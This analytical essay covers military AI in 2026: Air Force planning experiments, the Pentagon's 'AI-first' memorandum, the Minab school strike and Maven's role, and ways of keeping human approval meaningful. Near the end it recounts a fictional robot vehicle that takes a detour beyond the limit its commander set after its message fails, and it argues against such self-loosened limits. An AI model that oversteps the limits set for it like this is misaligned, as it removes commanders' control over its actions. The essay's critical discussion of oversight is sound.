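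The Air Force judged the plans itself, and its published accounts do not explain what made a plan "viable". Since the Air Force hopes to buy such tools, the results would be more convincing if outside planners graded the options without knowing whether people or software had produced them. Even so, the gap between 97 and 48 per cent is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that software can already help tired people with unfamiliar problems. Ohlund himself cautioned that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

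In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools from different companies, so that one identified an object, the next matched a capability to it and a third proposed what to do. Errors can build up along such a chain. If each tool is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 91 per cent of the time, or about 73 per cent if each is right 90 per cent of the time. Another round followed in July 2026, in which the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that researchers showed operators and companies measurements of each trial as it happened, but gives no results for speed or quality.

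### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum, published by the Department of War (2026), set up seven projects, including Agent Network, which is developing agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Several of the orders affect planning staffs directly. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint someone to lead AI integration. Exercises that do not use AI meaningfully now face a funding review. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and gave a board that meets monthly the power to waive requirements not set by law. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here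 means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

Under the 30-day target, officers may often have to relearn where their software tends to go wrong. But some of what they know should carry over, because the mix of failures in MA-Bench barely changed from one model to another. Checking for omissions, for example, would still be useful after an update.

Hegseth also ordered measurements of AI use and its effect on missions, and said these would largely determine future funding. In 2025 a senior official had said that under 2 per cent of the workforce used AI in their jobs. A headquarters that expects to lose funding if its usage stays that low has a reason to use AI tools even if nobody there trusts them.

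There is a better practical case for another of Hegseth's orders, which called for models without company restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. In the MA-Bench tests, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the crises. No staff could depend on a planning tool that does that, although removing the filter would not improve the plans.

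Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, think the push for rapid adoption changes who has the authority to make decisions. The memorandum does not formally transfer any command decision to software, but a program that reduces 300 options to three has made most of the choice.

Some of the new work is less alarming than the strategy's language. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technical experts built dozens of prototype apps with staff at US Transportation Command during the war with Iran. Moving supplies is a reasonable place to start, as the Defense Science Board suggested in 2016.

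### When plans arrive faster than anyone can check them

In the July 2025 round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent two minutes on each solution would need more than 200 hours to check one tool's output. In practice the officer would read only the top few, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the number of solutions.

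The same difficulty arises when every plan is for a different problem. Suppose software produces one plan a minute, each for moving a unit out of artillery fire. Four officers, each taking 12 minutes to check a plan, can check 20 an hour while 60 arrive. After three hours, 120 plans are waiting, which is six hours' work, and most of them are useless because the units have moved or the shells have landed.

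The staff could send all 60 plans unchecked, or check 20 and let the rest expire. Assume that a workable plan saves 0.2 lives on average, and that the officers catch 80 per cent of bad plans and never reject a good one. The net number of lives saved per hour would be:

| Plans that are workable | Lives lost per bad plan | Send all 60 unchecked | Check 20, drop the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | −27.6 | +0.4 |
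| 97% | 2 | +8.0 | +3.6 |
| 97% | 10 | −6.4 | +2.7 |

Sending every plan unchecked would be disastrous with the July 2025 tool, which produced workable plans 70 per cent of the time. With the September tool, which reached 97 per cent, checking would lead to about four deaths an hour, because 40 units would stay under fire while their plans waited for review. If a bad plan causes two deaths, the two policies lead to the same number of deaths when about 93 per cent of plans are workable.

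Supporters of speed are therefore right that people also die when planning is slow. Unaided planning may not be safe either, since more than half of the human options in the September experiment would not have worked. But the case for speed depends on how much harm a mistake does. The bottom row might describe plans for air strikes, where hitting one wrong building could kill ten people, and checking is clearly better even with the best tool.

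The obvious compromise is for officers to check most carefully where a mistake would be worst. They could check every strike plan in full and only glance at plans for withdrawing a unit or moving fuel. They could also ask the software for fewer options. The 80 per cent catch rate is probably optimistic, because people check less carefully when an aid is nearly always right. If 97 per cent of plans are sound, an officer would see only about one bad plan in 33.

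### Will airmen trust agents?

In autumn 2026 the Air Force was debating how to get its people to use agents. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions. Calibrated trust would be a better goal than comfort, since a crew can be comfortable with a bad agent.

Some people wanted to move quickly. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said in July, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis (2026), *‘Let the AI do it’*). Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of the weapons company Epirus, argued at a conference in September that people should begin in the loop but eventually only start the process and then stay out of it (Barrett (2026), *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt was talking about shooting down drones when there are only seconds to act, and his argument is much weaker for a planning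 staff that has an hour. His company also has a commercial interest in the matter.

Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for clear procedures, human verification of lethal actions and independent reviews of every AI-related failure. The proposals are sensible, but his list of past disasters supports them only weakly. It includes the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, which he himself attributes to wrong coordinates.

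The DASH experiments offer a small piece of evidence about how trust develops. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more after finding that some of their plans were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. Her trust sounds calibrated, because she had noticed what was wrong with the plans. But she was describing a short experiment to an Air Force publicist, and she might feel differently after six months of plans that were nearly always right.

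In the river crossing, new doctrine could specify who is responsible for an agent's plan and which plans a second officer must check. Training could include plans that omit something important, such as the hospital, to see whether officers notice. According to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, RAND has proposed short AI certificates that add up over a career and fit into existing military education. A certificate would be more useful if it required people to find errors as well as operate the software.

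Commanders could permit an agent to read the bridge surveys and draft a request for fuel trucks, but require a person to send it. They could widen the permissions as the agent built up a good record, and narrow them again whenever the model changed. If new models keep arriving within 30 days of release, an agent might rarely have time to build the record needed for wider permissions.

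## The Minab school strike and the value of human approval, 2026

On 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Within a few hours, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab while parents were hurrying there to take their children home.

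A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It counted fewer deaths than early reports by Michigan Public (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

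| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| Separate UN communication, July | At least 168, not a final count | No figure | EconoTimes |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 | Livingstone |
| US public radio, March | At least 165 | "Many" | Michigan Public |
| Iranian state media, March | At least 175 | "Many" | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

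The mission's count is probably the best, because it comes from an investigation and gives an exact number of children.

The missiles were almost certainly American. Human Rights Watch (2026) analysed 14 videos and photographs from the scene and about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years. DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026) reports that The New York Times, CNN and the BBC reached the same conclusion. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that President Trump had tried to blame Iran. But a US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, July).

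It is less clear what the planners knew. On 3 March, Al Jazeera (2026) called the targeting likely "deliberate". The missiles may well have hit their intended target, but that does not show that the planners knew it was a school. Lawyers can still object to how little the planners did to find out. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that those responsible could hardly deny that they consciously accepted the risk.

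### A school in the file of a naval base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which summarises reporting by CNN. The base was less than 100 yards from the school. The base may have been empty, since Minab's mayor said the military had left about 15 years earlier, according to an encyclopedia entry copied by doc.surf. Livingstone, however, describes it as a long-time naval installation.

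In 2019 an American analyst reviewing possible future targets noticed that a site on file as an Iranian naval facility was now a school, but nobody updated the database. The date comes from *Bloomberg узнал причину удара США по школе для девочек в Иране*, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva's short summary of a Bloomberg report. The station is a poor source on its own, and it seems to have mistaken the total of 168 deaths for the number of pupils. But The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, also describes a note that an analyst wrote years before the strike and that others missed, partly because the military's systems were not connected.

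There were other chances to catch the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that analysts can compare old and new satellite images for changes, but that it was unclear whether anyone had asked them to. Reuters found that the school had its own website (Air Force Times). The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the strike site before the attack, according to a September Bloomberg report summarised by EconoTimes.

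Most of this history comes from anonymous officials, whose first accounts conflicted. In March, one person told reporters that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another said that the list included an arms depot in the same area, and a third said there had been "some confusion" about why the building was listed. Bloomberg's later sources said that military records still labelled it a Guards facility. Anyone can check the evidence about the fence by comparing the satellite images.

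### Maven and Claude on the first day

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, a targeting map that grew out of Project Maven, together with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the two systems produced and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or one every 86 seconds. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

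Claude probably had little to do with the strike on the school. The Asser Institute cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for the first day. These accounts are compatible, because Maven contains several kinds of software and could have ranked an old database entry highly without a language model.

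### Four alleged causes

Officials and reporters have offered four main explanations for the strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, is one of the reports on pace.

| Alleged cause | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence and images | Satellite images show the separation, and several news organisations report the old record | Does not explain why later checks missed the error |
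| Staff cuts | Bloomberg linked the absence of civilian-harm specialists to cuts and to decisions about their role | A full team might still have missed this site among 1,000 |
| Pace | Military staff added hundreds of locations to possible target lists in the weeks before the war (Newswav), and analysts could not update every file (The New Arab) | The file had been wrong for about ten years |
| Overreliance on AI | Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff had too much confidence in Maven | Semafor's sources blamed people and not AI |

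The evidence for outdated intelligence is by far the strongest. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the September account, lists late updates to satellite imagery as a separate failure, but a newer image would have helped only if somebody had used it to correct the file. The other three causes could explain why nobody caught the error in time, so more than one cause may have contributed.

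Bloomberg's account deserves some weight because its sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. But those sources may have had reasons to emphasise one failure over another. Blaming the software takes some pressure off the commanders who approved the strike, while blaming an old database protects a system that the Pentagon wants more people to use. Without seeing the review, outsiders cannot tell how much evidence supports either claim.

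"Overreliance on AI" may also be a slightly misleading name for what happened. If Maven accurately repeated an entry in the official database, then the staff's mistake was to trust the entry. Maven could still have made this worse, because a planner who saw both the entry and Maven's recommendation might have taken them for two pieces of evidence, although the recommendation came from the entry. Lee and See's work on trust is useful because a planner who knew how Maven produced its recommendations would not have counted the same evidence twice.

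### How to tell whether the software mattered

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Even if the answer were yes, it would not show whether planners would have attacked the school without AI.

Human planners might have selected the school without Maven. American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, and people working by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong entry. Maven probably made little difference to the selection if the site was already on a first-day strike list before anyone used the software, but it mattered a great deal if it picked the site out of thousands of entries that no planner had considered attacking.

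The system's logs might show more, if the military kept them. The most useful details would be the date of the newest image on the screen, how long each reviewer had the file open, and how many other recommendations the same people rejected that day. If reviewers opened the underlying images less often when Maven ranked a site highly, that would be good evidence of overreliance.

The Pentagon could also run an experiment in which two groups of planners review the same 100 target files, ten of them out of date, and only one group uses Maven. If the group without Maven caught seven of the outdated files and the other caught three, the case against the software would be strong. If both caught three, the database and the training would look like the bigger problems.

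Neither the logs nor the experiment would measure the effect of the number of targets. If one file in 200 is out of date, a list of 400 targets will contain about two such files and a list of 1,000 about five. Software that lets a staff attack more targets will therefore lead to more mistaken strikes, even if the staff check each file as carefully as before. In the Somali figures, too, most of the additional deaths came from additional strikes.

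### An unpublished inquiry

The military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. An official expected the investigation to take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. CNN also reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

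Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth, asking him to name a publication date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The Pentagon had announced no date by 23 October.

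In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires the military to learn from the strike and prevent another. The military can do some of this in secret, but other armies use similar software and cannot learn much from the findings unless they can read them.

### Central Command's changes

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the command strengthened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. It also added more open-source intelligence, which is publicly available information such as a school's website. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether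 a building is military or civilian.

These changes address the failure that the evidence best supports. Software is well suited to this work because it can compare thousands of old and new images without the lapses in attention that affect people, and it might well have flagged a new fence and a second entrance. CNA had recommended similar alarms in 2022, including one for hospital emblems.

However, Maven cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. An analyst noticed the school in 2019, but the warning never reached the database. If Maven flags another school, someone still has to correct the entry, or the next planner will be working from the old one. If most flags are false alarms, busy staff will probably start dismissing them.

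The reforms also came while the Pentagon was under orders to adopt AI faster. The presidential memorandum of June made assurance, the work of establishing that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not assign this work to an office or direct any money to it, while requiring the department to deploy new models within a month.

### Whether a human decided

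Retired general David Petraeus said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting at Minab but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry, but it fits the other evidence. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and Pentagon officials say the system does not select or remove targets by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who had promised that humans would always make the final decision, later testified that the school strike "correlated" with a US attack.

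Petraeus is probably right, but critics of AI targeting mostly accept that a person gives the approval and question its value. On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

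To illustrate her argument, suppose that ten of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. If reviewers approve 99 per cent of the right targets and 99 per cent of the wrong ones, 1 per cent of the approved targets will still be wrong, even though a person has approved every strike. If they instead reject eight of the ten wrong targets and 50 of the 990 right ones, they will approve 942, of which two, or about 0.2 per cent, are wrong. Approval provides a check only if the reviewer is more likely to reject a wrong target than a right one.

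The person who approved the Minab strike seems to have had a file that described the school as a military site. If so, they would probably have made the same decision whether the building held sailors or children. The problem was more extreme in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an American jet, when the officer who gave the order to ready the launchers did not realise he was approving a launch.

This argument applies to nearly all command, so the problem should not be treated as unique to AI. A general who approved a target list in 1991 also relied on staff and hadn't examined every photograph. But when people compiled a list by hand, several of them had looked at each file. If software now does much of that work, the final approver may be one of the few people who could notice a mistake, and so needs better evidence than the general did.

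Human approval also gives someone the authority to stop a strike when new information arrives, and makes it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards. Both are good reasons to keep it, although accountability after a strike doesn't protect the people in the building.

### More time, more evidence and better records

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time. According to earlier work summarised in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a power to intervene means little unless the operator has time to understand the information and decide. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which about 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The Pentagon could find the staff to do this for buildings, since they don't move and can be reviewed before a war starts.

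Hepworth and colleagues also note that the delay could be fatal when the target is a launcher about to fire. A more basic objection in the Minab case is that a reviewer could have studied the wrong file for half an hour and still approved it. Reviewers may also leave the file open and do something else until the time is up.

A requirement for independent evidence would probably have done more. Before an attack on a fixed site, for example, it could require a recent image and one source that does not draw on the target database, either of which might have revealed the school. After the first reports of the US findings, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions and opposed basing targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations.

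It can be hard to know whether two sources are independent. Three reports may repeat the same old entry, and a program that summarises them may hide this. An enemy who learned of the rule could also set up a fake school website to protect an arms depot. Commanders would then lose some legitimate targets, or would need better evidence than a website before calling off an attack. That seems acceptable for a planned strike on a building, but soldiers under fire may not have time to find a second source.

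Armed forces could also record every recommendation that staff reject, with the reason. These records would help investigators see whether reviewers were exercising any judgement. But the number of rejections alone is hard to interpret. If staff reject two of 1,000 recommendations, either the recommendations were excellent or nobody was checking them. Planting a few wrong files during exercises would show whether reviewers were checking.

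The main danger is that commanders would use the records to set quotas. A unit that has to show a 5 per cent rejection rate can easily reject 50 unimportant sites and approve the rest without reviewing them. The records would also be classified, so the public might have to wait as long for them as it has for the Minab report.

### Handlers and commands given in advance

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes treating the people who work with military AI as handlers, like the soldiers who handle combat dogs. A dog's handler cannot explain exactly how the dog makes its choices, but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants an AI system's handler to be present while developers train it, to try to trick or break it, to take it into the field, and to help repair and retrain it afterwards. The handler would be responsible for what the system did and for stopping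 an attack that seemed too dangerous.

The proposal addresses a real weakness, since many operators see a system only after its developers have finished it. Someone who had spent months trying to fool Maven might have learned that it accepted old database entries without verifying them, and would then have known to check their dates.

Wood acknowledges that a dog's mistake affects one place, while a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. He also acknowledges that soldiers may become too attached to a machine, citing a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. He proposes pairing the handler with the program rather than the vehicle it controls, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the vehicle is lost.

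Two further objections seem more serious. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, a handler might never get to know one system well. A handler's instincts also depend on noticing something unusual, and at Minab Maven's behaviour may have seemed normal because the mistake was in one record among thousands. A handler could then take the blame for an error that an intelligence office had failed to correct for years.

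The remaining proposal is to decide in advance what a machine may do. Devitt introduced the idea in *Meaningful human command* (2023), modelling it on the instructions patients leave about their medical care in case they cannot speak for themselves. A commander would define which actions an autonomous system could take in different situations. Hepworth and colleagues adapt this to mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates a purpose and limits and lets them choose the method. They argue that direct control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and fails when an enemy jams the link.

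They illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to ask before making any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the best way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the news finally arrives, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

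Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and the vehicle exceeded its limit by only about a minute on an hour's journey. But it did so when communications had failed and the commander had no other means of control. The detour also turns out well only because the story was written that way. A weapon that loosened its own limits whenever it lost contact would be much more dangerous. Limits on the use of force would have to stay fixed when the link failed, even if the weapon sometimes missed a real target as a result.

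Commands given in advance also depend on the information the machine has. An order never to attack a school would not have saved the one in Minab, because the database did not list it as a school. Requiring a new image and a fresh check of a building's use before any attack might have saved it. But someone would have had to think of that rule before the war, and commanders would have had to follow it on the first day, when they had 1,000 targets to attack.
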